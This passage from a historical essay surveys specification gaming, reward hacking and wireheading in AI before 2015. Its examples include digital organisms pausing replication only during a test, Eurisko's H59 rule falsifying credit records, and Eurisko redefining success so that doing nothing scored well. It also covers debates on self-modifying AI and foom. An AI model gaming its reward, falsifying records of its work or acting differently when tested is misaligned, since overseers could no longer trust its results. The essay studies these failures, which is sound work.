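Floreano and Mondada ran their experiment on a real robot partly because they distrusted simulations. Each of the 80 networks in a generation drove the robot for 24 seconds, followed by five seconds of random movement to move it elsewhere, so a generation took 39 minutes and 100 generations took nearly three days. A simulator could run much faster, but a network that worked in one might not work on a robot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had warned in 1992 that programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are so hard to simulate.

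Evolutionary algorithms make a simulator's errors more harmful, because selection can favour networks that depend on those errors. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and supplied a well-tested model of the forces between them. The algorithm found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why it had violated the laws of physics, Punch's team questioned why the model had allowed this. After a correction to the model, the next solutions violated a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The model had presumably worked well for arrangements that physicists would consider, but the algorithm also tried arrangements they would not.

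Evolved virtual creatures gained speed from errors in the simulated physics. A circuit evolved on a real chip depended on that chip's manufacturing quirks and the temperature of the laboratory.

Nick Jakobi, at the University of Sussex, used random noise to stop robots from relying on a simulator's faults. In 1995 he, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey built a simulator from measurements of a real Khepera robot. They evolved networks in it to avoid obstacles and seek light, using different amounts of noise, then loaded the networks onto the robot. Its behaviour matched the simulation very well when the simulated noise was about as strong as the robot's own. A network evolved with too little noise can depend on a precision that real sensors lack, while one evolved with too much can come to depend on the noise itself.

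By 1997 Jakobi had turned this finding into a general method. The designer decides which features of the world the robot needs for its task, which Jakobi called the base set, and models them reasonably well. Everything else in the simulator changes at random from trial to trial, enough that a network relying on it will sometimes fail. The base set also varies a little, to allow for errors in the model. The algorithm favours networks that do well in every trial.

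For example, suppose one network does the task and scores 60 in each trial, while another scores 90 by exploiting the exact way the simulated robot bounces off a wall. If the bounce is always the same, selection favors the second network. If the simulator varies the bounce so that the trick works in only one trial in five and scores nothing in the others, the second network's average falls to 18, well below the first's. The designer can prevent the exploit this way without knowing that the trick exists or how real robots bounce.

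Jakobi tested the method on two tasks with deliberately crude simulators. In one, a Khepera robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to remember which side when it reached a junction. In the other, a robot with a camera had to distinguish a triangle from a square under very noisy lighting. Networks that were reliable in simulation also worked robustly on the real robots. These were good tests of Brooks's warning, but both tasks were small, and the designer could fairly easily identify what the robot needed to rely on. Adding noise to the rest of the simulator will not remove a serious fault in the base set or correct a fitness function that rewards the wrong thing.

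Randomness can even become part of an exploit, as Charles Ofria found with the digital organisms that stopped replicating during a separate test meant to remove faster mutants. The test always used the same inputs, and those inputs had come to trigger the pause. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time. If an organism performs such a task with probability $p$, its chance of skipping it during the test and then performing it afterwards is

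$$p(1-p),$$

which is highest, at one in four, when $p$ is a half. Ofria finally solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the main environment and removing any that replicated faster than their ancestors. There was no longer a separate test for them to pass.

### The player that exhausted its opponents' memory

In 1997 Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament. Students wrote programs to play a version of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, where the first to get five in a row won. Most entries searched ahead through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network.

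The network's output gave the coordinates of its next move. To cover a wide range of distances, the student used output units whose value grew exponentially with their input. An input of 2 gives about 7, while an input of 10 gives about 22,000. The network could therefore place a move very far from the rest of the game, and it won many games by doing so right away. Opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

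Such a crash is plausible because a board 22,000 squares on each side has 484 million squares, and storing it would have needed several times the memory of an ordinary 1997 computer, even at one byte per square. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have had no trouble. The distant move did nothing to get five in a row, so a competent opponent that didn't crash would have gained a free turn.

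As with Eurisko's lifeboat, the move was legal and the player won, but this loophole was in the other students' programs rather than in the rules. The move would have gained nothing if the tournament had paused after a crash and let the opponent continue with more memory.

The story is one of the recollections published in 2018, but anyone could check the mechanism by rebuilding the network's output units and a program with an expanding board. The account does not give the student's name, the number of games, or the opponents the network faced while it was evolving. Selection could favour the distant move only if some of those opponents crashed too. If none did, the move may have been a by-product of the exponential outputs and won the tournament by chance. The recollection is good evidence that distant moves crashed other programs, but weaker evidence that the network evolved to make them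 for that reason.

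## How researchers explained and prevented loopholes before 2015

The student who evolved the five-in-a-row player only needed to know how to tell which side had won, not how to play well. This was the main attraction of learning from scores and rewards. In 1996, Kaelbling and colleagues called the promise "beguiling" but warned of formidable computational obstacles to fulfilling it. The central issues they listed included exploration, delayed rewards and states that the agent cannot fully observe, but not the choice of reward. They did advise designers to choose carefully how an agent adds up its rewards over time.

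Randløv wrote that a person who knew only the rules of chess could in principle train an agent to play by rewarding it for a win and punishing it for a loss. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004) describes tasks that people cannot do well but can score, such as playing master-level chess or running a national power grid.

These descriptions leave out how hard it is to write a reward function that scores every attempt a search might produce, including attempts nobody has imagined, without a person looking at each one to notice when something is wrong.

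### Six explanations and their remedies

When a program exploited this difference, its makers usually explained the result in one of six ways, and their explanation determined what they changed.

Calling the result a bug, as Lenat did with H59, suggested a quick local repair, which was often enough. But an ordinary bug makes a program depart from its specification, so a tester can find it by comparing the two. That comparison would have found nothing wrong with H59 or with the reward that sent the bicycle in circles, because both ran exactly as written and the fault was in the specification.

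Researchers who blamed loopholes on missing constraints added those constraints, sometimes in advance. Barto (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning in Motor Control*, describes a simulated arm that Lipitkas and colleagues trained in 1993 to reach for points in space. The score fell with the hand's final distance from the target and with its speed as it passed, so the arm could not get full marks by swinging through the target without stopping. A designer can add such a term only after thinking of the loophole it closes, and still won't know how many other terms are missing.

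Researchers could also blame a loophole on the way a system assigned credit. Barto distinguishes between deciding which parts of a complex system deserve credit for a result and deciding which of many earlier actions do. Better methods of assigning credit were among the main achievements of the period. They would have helped with the useless rule in a classifier system that shared in rewards it had not earned, but they cannot help when the system is rewarded for the wrong result.

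A game that the Soviet cyberneticist Mikhail Tsetlin presented in 1965 illustrates this. When a buzzer sounds, each of many players, unable to see the others, raises one or two fingers. A referee works out what percentage raised one finger and pays every player a fixed amount, with a probability that depends only on that percentage. If each player uses a good enough learning rule, the group almost certainly settles at a percentage where the chance of payment is at a local maximum. This solves a hard credit assignment problem, because each player's pay depends mostly on what the others did. If the referee wanted 30 percent but mistakenly wrote a payment rule that peaks at 70, the players would settle at 70 percent just as reliably.

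When simulated swimming creatures drew energy from rounding errors, the natural explanation was a poor simulator. The remedies were to make the simulator more accurate or to add noise, as Jakobi did. By 2013, roboticists were also building models that represented their own uncertainty, to keep learners from exploiting the models' inaccuracies. These remedies do not help when a creature exploits a loophole by falling over in an accurate simulation.

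Researchers who thought the search had stopped at a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best available, could add more random exploration or restart the search from a different point. A local optimum is a good explanation for two backgammon players that keep drawing level, and probably for the bicycle. It does not explain the soccer agent's behaviour if touching the ball earned more than scoring.

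The remaining explanation was that the program had found something clever, in which case nothing needed repair. Randløv describes how Tesauro's backgammon program played one opening position differently from the experts. When people compared the two moves by calculating probabilities, the program's move was better. This discovery was easy to welcome because the program was rewarded for winning, which was also what the experts wanted. Eurisko's lifeboat was harder to welcome, even though it also won, because the organisers had wanted something besides a winner.

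### A test for telling the faults apart

Andrew Ng taught his machine-learning students at Stanford how to choose among several of these explanations. In his example, a helicopter controller had learned in a simulator by minimising a cost function, but it flew badly. The students were to use the same cost function to compare it with a human pilot.

| What the comparison finds | Where the fault probably lies |
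|---|---|
| The controller flies well in the simulator and badly in reality | The simulator |
| It flies badly in the simulator, and the human pilot has a lower cost | The learning algorithm |
| It flies badly in the simulator, and the human pilot's cost is no lower | The cost function |

The last row describes specification gaming. If the worse flight gets the better score, no improvement to the learning algorithm will help. Dantzig's vinegar diet would have been easy to place in this row, because no sensible meal could match its dry weight within the calorie limit.

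The test has two weaknesses. It needs someone who can already do the task, so it can't be used for tasks that people can score but not perform. It also stops after finding one fault. Riding the bicycle straight to the goal probably scored better than circling, so a researcher using the test would have blamed the learning algorithm and left the faulty reward in place.

### The vacuum cleaner that made its own dirt

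Russell and Norvig (1995) warned about rewards of this kind in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They propose judging a vacuum-cleaning agent by how much dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift, but add in a footnote that "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning" and quickly clean it up. They explain that the real goal is a clean floor, but cleanliness is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. The example shows why designers use proxies even when they know what they want.

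A later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, apparently from 2010, moves the warning into the main text and changes the agent's trick. The agent now cleans up the dirt, dumps it all on the floor and cleans it up again. The chapter recommends awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a penalty for electricity and noise. As a general rule, designers should write the performance measure "according to what one actually wants in the environment" rather than according to how they think the agent should behave.

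The two tricks need different fixes, as an example with invented numbers shows. A room has ten squares with one piece of dirt on each. The agent picks up one piece a minute for 480 minutes, and dumping everything takes one minute. A third agent spends its first minute bringing in 100 more pieces, which it spreads evenly over the room.

| Behaviour | Pieces cleaned up | Pieces held at the end | Clean squares, added up over every minute |
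|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the room once and stops | 10 | 10 | 4,755 |
| Cleans, dumps and cleans again | 437 | 7 | 2,393 |
| Brings in 100 pieces and cleans everything | 110 | 110 | 4,195 |

The middle measure comes from *The Vacuum World*, a program from a University of Washington course. According to its description, the agent earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, and loses one point for every step and 1,000 points if it fails to return home. However, the code counts the dirt inside the agent when it calculates the score, so an agent that dumped a piece and picked it up again would gain nothing and lose points for the extra steps. Dirt from outside would still count in full, if the agent had any way to fetch it.

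The honest cleaner ranks first only in the last column. The later edition acknowledges that even this measure leaves something out, since an agent that does a mediocre job all day can have the same average as one that cleans energetically and takes long breaks. If the room belonged to a family, an agent that could lock them out would score higher than any of the three.

Both editions also reject asking an agent how well it has done. The 1995 text says that some agents would delude themselves, and the later one says that an agent could achieve "perfect rationality" simply by believing its performance was perfect. Such self-delusion is close to what people now call wireheading, and it is why the chapter defines success by the state of the environment. H59 would technically have satisfied this rule, because it did not assess its own performance but altered a record that other parts of Eurisko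 treated as fact.

### The chess player that only took pieces

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto (1998) advised rewarding a chess-playing agent only for winning, not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Otherwise, the agent might find a way to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game".

Suppose a chess agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for each piece or pawn it captures. A quick checkmate after two captures earns 1.2. Taking all 15 of the opponent's capturable pieces and pawns and then blundering into a draw earns 1.5, because the small bonuses add up to more than the value of a win.

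The advice follows from the principle that the reward should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. In another chapter, Sutton and Barto note that prior knowledge about rewards can easily be supplied through the agent's initial estimates. Five years later, Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping is equivalent to setting those initial estimates, so the safe form of shaping follows the textbook's rule.

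In one of the book's exercises, a robot receives 1 point for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting, and the reader must explain why it never gets better at escaping. It doesn't improve because every escape is worth the same, whether it takes 20 steps or 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, the quick escape would be worth about 0.82 and the slow one about 0.13. The reader must also say whether the designer has effectively communicated the goal to the agent, which is a question about specification, although the exercise doesn't use that term.

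Some of the book's own examples are less carefully designed. It mentions researchers who rewarded a walking robot for forward motion at each time step, although Sims's creatures had earned a similar reward by falling over. It also suggests giving a robot a point for each drinks can collected "and confirmed as empty". The added condition stops the robot from taking full cans, but a robot that can open its own bin could still collect the same can twice, as in the vacuum cleaner example.

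At least one researcher who later ran into the problem had access to the warning. Randløv's article of January 1998 cites both textbooks, and Sutton and Barto thank her in their preface for reading drafts. Later that year she and Alstrøm reported the bicycle that circled because of a reward for making progress. She may not have read the chapter with the chess example. Even if she had, it would be unfair to call the bicycle a lapse, because the textbook's advice covered what to avoid but was less helpful when the recommended reward was too rare to learn from, as with a distant goal.

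Sutton and Barto also placed the source of the reward outside the agent, because an agent should not be able "to simply decree that the reward has been received". They drew the boundary at the limit of the agent's control, so anything the agent could change at will was by definition part of the agent, and the reward was not. This gives engineers a requirement but no method for meeting it. Eurisko did not meet it, because its rules could write in the records of credit.

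### Kerr and Goodhart

The management scholar Steven Kerr had described the same kind of failure twenty years before the textbooks. His paper "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975) collected cases in which institutions rewarded one thing but wanted another. Universities hoped for good teaching but rewarded research. Orphanages existed partly to place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige depended on how many children lived there, so directors had reason to make adoption difficult. The soccer agent that kept the ball instead of scoring had much the same mismatch between its reward and the intended goal.

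Kerr also argued that this kept happening partly because managers are fascinated by "objective" criteria and so reward what they can count. He advised them to find out which behaviour their system currently rewarded before complaining about the people in it. This advice is also sound for reward functions, and it resembles Ng's comparison of scores.

The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in the same year that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

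Kerr's orphanages had a bad incentive from the beginning. Goodhart described a measure that works well until people act on it, which is closer to what happened when Schoenauer's algorithm searched for rock layouts that satisfied the geologists' criterion.

There is little sign that this work influenced AI. Russell and Norvig's footnote cites neither Kerr nor Goodhart, and neither does the version of the warning in the later edition. All five references in Randløv's article are to work on AI and machine learning. These few texts can't show what the whole field had read, and someone may well have made the connection in print before 2015. When Lehman and colleagues published their collection in 2018, they compared flawed fitness functions with Goodhart's law as a matter of course.

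AI researchers lost something by neglecting Kerr's work, though perhaps not much. It would have given them a general diagnosis and many examples, but it would not have shown them how to write a better reward, because Kerr's remedies depended on managers who could see what their employees were doing and change the rules.

### Inferring the reward from an expert

Around 2000, some researchers began to treat the reward as something to discover, because for tasks like driving it is hard to write down. The later edition lists possible goals for an automated taxi, including a quick, safe, legal and comfortable trip, low fuel consumption and high profits, and notes that some of these conflict. A good driver balances them but can't say how many minutes of delay a smoother ride is worth.

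In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the usual problem. They started from the behaviour of an expert and asked which rewards would make it optimal. Number the actions so that the expert takes action 1 in every state. Let $R$ be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from one state to another. The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when

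$$(P_1 - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I-\gamma P_1)^{-1}R$ is the list of values of all the states if the agent goes on behaving like the expert. The condition therefore says that the expert's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

Too many rewards pass this test. Suppose an expert always walks down a corridor to a door. A reward of 1 at the door would explain this, as would a penalty everywhere else. A reward of zero everywhere also passes, because it makes every action optimal, including the expert's. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward doesn't change its best policies, so the expert's behaviour is equally consistent with the reward with or without shaping.

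Ng and Russell chose among the candidate rewards by looking for ones under which the expert's action beat the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards. The formulation is linear, so they could solve it by linear programming. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states, which in the corridor would mean a reward only at the door.

Four years later Pieter Abbeel and Ng showed that an agent could do without the exact reward. Their method, apprenticeship learning, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as a car's lane or whether it has just hit something. Nobody has to know the weights. Write $\phi(s)$ for the list of features in state $s$, and

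$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

for the discounted amount of each feature that policy $\pi$ produces. If the unknown weights are $w$, the policy's return is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. When the length of $w$ is at most 1, a policy $\pi$ and the expert $E$ satisfy

$$|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(E)\,| \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi)-\mu(E)\| .$$

An agent whose features all nearly match the expert's therefore does nearly as well as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm guesses weights under which the expert clearly beats every policy found so far, trains a new policy using those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert much of an advantage. Abbeel and Ng tested it in a driving simulator, where it learned several styles from short demonstrations, including hitting as many other cars as possible.

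An agent that matches an expert no longer tries to get as much of each feature as it can. If "touching the ball" were a feature in the soccer task and a good player touched the ball 40 times a game, a policy that touched it 1,000 times would be a poor match. Matching an expert directly discourages most of the recorded exploits, which pushed some quantity far beyond anything a person would produce.

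The method's weak point is the list of features. If nobody includes the distance to pedestrians, an agent can match the expert on every listed feature and still drive far too close to them. The designer no longer has to say how much each feature matters but, as with constraints, still has to think of every one that does. The method also needs an expert to learn from, and an agent that imitates one closely is unlikely to improve on the expert's play, for example by finding a better backgammon opening.

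### Rewards that suit a limited agent

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto questioned the textbook advice in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), which asked whether an agent should always receive the designer's own goal as its reward. Their work addressed what became known as the optimal reward problem. Barto had also taken part in the earlier debate, proposing shaping with Gullapalli in 1992 and co-writing the 1998 warning against rewarding subgoals.

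They separated two quantities that most work treated as one. The designer judges an agent's whole life by some measure $G$, while the agent learns from a reward $R$. The optimal reward is the one that leads this particular agent to the best result by the designer's measure:

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,G \mid \text{the agent learns from } R\,].$$

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a grid with food in one place and water in another, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Success was measured only by hunger, but the best rewards the search found also penalised thirst. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, states the general finding that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. Their method gradually adjusts the reward during the agent's lifetime using the agent's experience, which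 earlier attempts had ignored.

For example, an agent starts at the dead end of a corridor, ten steps from the goal, and the designer cares only about it reaching the goal. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it sees no reward until it is next to the goal, so it wanders at random until then and takes 82 steps on average. If it also receives a point for every step towards the goal, it walks straight there in ten.

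This second reward is the same as the bicycle's, with no penalty for moving away from the goal. It is harmless here because an agent that looks one step ahead cannot plan to step back so that it can step forward again. If an agent with the same reward plans 100 steps ahead and the goal itself is worth 5 points, walking straight there earns 15 points, while going back and forth earns about 50. This agent will therefore put off reaching the goal for as long as it can.

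In this framework, the optimal reward depends on the agent, so the best reward for a weak agent may contain a loophole that only a stronger agent can use. A designer who improved the agent would have to search for the best reward again. For an agent with no limits, no reward would be better than the designer's own measure, $G$. However, the researchers mainly wanted to help limited agents, and they assumed that the designer could write down $G$ correctly.

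### A problem without a common name

By 2015 researchers had most of what they needed for a general account of loopholes. They knew that an optimiser can satisfy a proxy without achieving the goal, they had a theorem about which bonuses are safe, and they had methods for inferring a reward from behaviour. But they didn't usually treat these as parts of one subject, and they used different terms. Lenat wrote of a bug, Pollack and Blair of a mediocre stable state, and Russell and Norvig of getting what you ask for. Someone who had just seen a robot exploit a loophole would therefore have had trouble finding out that a discovery program had done something similar in the early 1980s.

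Some researchers did look beyond single experiments. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell gave the same explanation for the bicycle and the soccer agent. By 2013, roboticists were describing reinforcement learning algorithms as notorious for exploiting rewards in unforeseen ways. In one of their examples, a robot had to keep bouncing a ball on a racket, and its reward depended partly on how close the ball came to a target height. The robot could do fairly well by holding the racket up with the ball resting on it. The roboticists were making a general point about the method, but they listed it as one practical difficulty among many, alongside worn parts and slow sensors.

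Few if any mainstream AI researchers seem to have argued that the problem would get worse as systems improved, though writers on the risks of advanced AI did, mostly outside the technical literature. Russell and Norvig came close in 1995 when they wrote that it would take "some clever agent" to bring in the dirt, since a stupid one would presumably just clean the floor, but they did not develop the idea. None of these researchers seems to have tested it directly by giving the same flawed reward to increasingly capable learners and seeing when the intended behaviour gave way to the exploit.

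## How the early cases entered arguments about AI risk

Decades earlier, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a badly chosen purpose becomes more dangerous as machines grow faster and more capable. He had no recorded case of a machine exploiting its instructions, and he illustrated the danger with fables about magic.

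### Wiener's argument from fables

Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can only produce what people have put into it. Some checkers programs reviewed past games and adjusted the weights they gave to pieces, mobility and other factors. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat their programmers. Wiener said people who had played against them found originality in their tactics and even in the weights.

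Norbert Wiener worried that even if people could eventually understand what a machine was doing, it might finish its task long before they did, just as a fast car can hit a wall before the driver reacts. He argued that people who cannot interrupt a machine in time have to be sure beforehand that they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener called the magic in several tales literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, can't stop it and nearly drowns. Wiener also included the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights*, which fits less well because that genie means to kill the fisherman and isn't misreading a wish.

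Wiener described two hypothetical machines with bad purposes. One was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he can't sell all the bottles. The other was a learning machine that controls weapons and has trained on a war game, since nobody could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the country's survival. Twenty-one years later, Eurisko used fleets that nobody planned to build to win a war game by exploiting the game's rules.

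The real machines in Wiener's article did nothing of this kind. The checkers programs came closest to showing a faulty specification, because they were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. They used the same strategy throughout the game, and counting pieces is a poor guide to winning once few are left. Wiener expected further learning to correct this and did not connect it with the fables.

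Dantzig's computer had already provided a better example in the early 1950s, when it prescribed gallons of vinegar, but he didn't publish the story until 1990. The disasters Wiener described require both a wrong purpose and a machine that nobody can stop in time. Dantzig's story would have supported only the first half of that argument, because he could read each menu before he ate anything. Lenat likewise had time to find H59, the rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries.

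The LessWrong post "Norbert Wiener's paper 'Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation'" notes a "strong overlap" between Wiener's paper and the site's own discussions of AI risk. Its author describes being struck by the similarity, which suggests that at least some people there had reached these ideas without reading Wiener.

### H59 as an example of wireheading

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) used a recorded case instead of fables like Wiener's. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his book-length proposal describes how to build an AI that would benefit people and keep doing so as it rewrote itself. He thought devil's-contract stories, in which a wish-granter twists the wording of a request, were mostly examples of people attributing human motives to machines.

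He quoted in full Lenat's account of H59 and the story of the rule that deleted itself. He saw both as examples of a general problem, in which a self-modifying system damages its own goals or spreads content that exploits them. He called this "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI".

Yudkowsky also granted that Lenat's repair, a protected level of code, had worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI. But he thought it was "not a viable solution in the long term" because an AI that keeps improving will eventually need to improve its goal system too. He proposed instead giving the AI knowledge about the danger, so that it would treat any change that explicitly referred to the goal system as possibly harmful and make the change only if it could predict the consequences well enough. This restriction would relax as the AI became better at prediction.

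This ban probably would not have covered H59, which only wrote its own name in lists of discoverers. An instruction to do that need not mention the goal system. For the ban to apply, the programmers would have had to tell Eurisko that those lists affected its goals, and if they had known that, they could have protected the lists directly.

Yudkowsky also argued against a common fear that subgoals would take over an AI. He said that subgoals cannot promote or protect themselves, because a higher-level process chooses every action by how well it serves the final goals. He was describing the system he wanted to build. In Eurisko, by contrast, a heuristic with a high Worth could raise the priority of the tasks it proposed, so a rule could gain influence without serving the program's purpose.

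Such tampering later became widely known as wireheading. The word goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let them press a lever for a pleasurable shock. The rats kept pressing it and neglected food and sleep. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defines wireheading in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) as triggering the reward system directly instead of doing what the reward was for. He also counts forged money and bought product reviews as examples. These are closer to H59 than the rats are, because H59 had no feelings or goals and benefited from falsifying a record that others relied on.

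### Would a more capable system wirehead?

Eurisko, a simple program, had cheated, but several of these writers argued that a cleverer program would cheat less.

Yudkowsky called it a fallacy to think that an AI's indicator of success must become its real goal. He argued that an AI considering a change that would break its goal system and leave it with an enormous pleasure count would judge the result by its current goals, see that they would go unmet, and reject the change. On this view, H59 was the kind of mistake a moderately mature AI would recognise as bad.

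In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro similarly argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would show certain tendencies unless its designers counteracted them, including a tendency to protect the system that measures its success. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he described H59 as a "parasite" rule that searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among their proposers. But he expected advanced systems to work hard to avoid such behaviour.

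His example was a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as possible and which stores its win count in memory. It could rewrite the count instead of playing. The table compares the two choices using invented numbers.

| What the machine maximises | Plays chess for a month | Rewrites the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Games actually won | 100 | 0 |
| Final reading of the counter | 100 | 1,000,000 |

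Omohundro's machine belongs in the top row, so it leaves the counter alone. He said this depends on the machine correctly representing "games of chess" and "winning". That is a large assumption, because in the early cases designers failed to express what they wanted. Eurisko was closer to the bottom row, because it favoured rules with a high recorded Worth and had no separate representation of a real discovery to check the record against.

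By 2014, according to Yampolskiy, there was a consensus that agents able to foresee the results of changing themselves would not wirehead. Yudkowsky had supported this view with a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die. Yampolskiy objected that the thought experiment assumes Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. A real agent would have to predict the effects of changing itself, and would sometimes be wrong.

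He supposed that an agent judges such changes with 99 percent accuracy. If each change it accepts has an independent 1 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance that $n$ changes are all safe is

$$0.99^n ,$$

which falls to a half after 69 changes and to about 1 percent after 460. Since a superintelligent machine would make trillions of decisions a second, Yampolskiy concluded that it would go astray as soon as someone turned it on. That overstates the case, because very few of those decisions need be about altering itself. An agent that made ten such changes a year would have a 90 percent chance of getting through its first year. His weaker point still holds, that small risks accumulate if an agent keeps rewriting itself and can't undo its mistakes.

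Yampolskiy agreed with Yudkowsky that hiding or protecting the reward function should work for systems less capable than people, but thought it was "likely to backfire" with a superintelligent one. The restriction might limit what the system could do, and the system might break through it or influence its designers to lift it.

Critics can object to citing H59 as a warning because an ordinary repair was enough. Neither writer disputed this for Eurisko, although the evidence is only that Lenat reported no later trouble. They doubted that such a repair would keep working in much more capable systems, and a case from the early 1980s cannot settle that question.

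### Nights when Eurisko did nothing

Yampolskiy wrote that examples of wireheading by machines were very rare, and both of his historical examples came from Eurisko. One was H59. For the other, he quoted Lenat, who often left the program running overnight and found it "dead" the next morning. Eurisko had changed its own standards so that "making no errors at all" counted as much as making productive discoveries, and it could meet the new standard by shutting down.

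As an example with invented numbers, suppose a night's work has a 60 percent chance of producing a good discovery and a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. If a good discovery earns one point and nothing else counts, working earns 0.6 points on average and doing nothing earns 0. If an error-free night also earns a point, working earns 0.65 points on average and doing nothing earns 1.

In this story Eurisko changed the standard of judgement, whereas H59 only falsified the evidence. The story is therefore the better example of a system that changes its own goals, but its source is less clear. Yampolskiy attributes the words to Lenat's 1983 paper, but their conversational tone, with Lenat hurrying in each morning to see what the program had found, is more like a later recollection than a technical report. The story is plausible, since the log of March 1981 shows Eurisko editing a copy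 of the unit that defined Worth.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy states flatly that simple reinforcement-learning agents do wirehead. He relied on a mathematical proof by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that an idealised agent of this kind would use a "delusion box", a device for controlling what it observes, to give itself reward. The proof concerns a theoretical agent, so it doesn't add to the number of recorded cases.

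Yampolskiy also warned of endless reward loops. His examples were people and automated scripts that repeat simple actions in online games to collect points, though the simulated bicycle and the soccer agent would also have fit.

Recorded cases had not replaced fables in these arguments. To illustrate how machines might carry out orders too literally, Yampolskiy imagined an AI that makes everyone happy by killing everyone, so that no unhappy person remains. He also retold a joke about a 60-year-old man who wishes for a wife 30 years younger than himself and instantly turns 90. He discussed the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to write wishes without loopholes. Their wish for immortality specified how fast injuries must heal and which definition of a year applied, but it still attracted a long list of corrections. Yampolskiy thought that adding detail would not solve the problem,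 because a more capable machine might find a loophole that people could not understand.

### The fleets and self-improvement

Eurisko also featured in arguments that an AI might improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the program arguably marked the dawn of "seed AI", his term for an AI built to improve its own design. The tournament wins made this more impressive, since a program that revised its own rules had beaten experienced players.

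In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI risk with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. "Foom" was their word for a burst of self-improvement in which one AI quickly overtakes everyone else.

Yudkowsky did not present Eurisko as a small foom. He emphasised that it could alter even the rules by which it altered other rules, which neither natural selection nor human learning could do to the same degree, and yet it ran out of steam. Its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. He compared such processes to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to $k$ more, and $k$ is less than 1, a single improvement eventually produces a total of

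$$1 + k + k^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} .$$

That is ten improvements if $k$ is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. A small change near the threshold could therefore have a very large effect, so a program that stalled would be weak evidence about one slightly better at improving itself. Eurisko is hard to use this way because nobody measured anything like $k$ for it, and it may have been close to the threshold or far from it.

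Hanson replied that Lenat had drawn a different lesson. Lenat had come to think that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated the design of the learning system. He spent most of the rest of his career on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. If Lenat was right, an AI could not get far ahead quickly through a clever redesign alone, because it would still need a great deal of knowledge, much of it from other people's work. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was a waste of Lenat's talent.

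Lenat also attributed much of the earlier program AM's success to the close relationship between Lisp and mathematics, because of which altered code often produced sensible concepts. Altering heuristics worked only after he redesigned how the program stored them, so self-modification depended on a change a person had made.

The fleets are weaker evidence for rapid self-improvement than the tournament results suggest. Yudkowsky wrote in the debate that Eurisko became champion without ever having fought a human. Its practice battles did not involve human opponents, but Lenat had guided the search and gave himself most of the credit. His contribution matters little, however, when the fleets are cited as evidence that the wargame's rules had loopholes.

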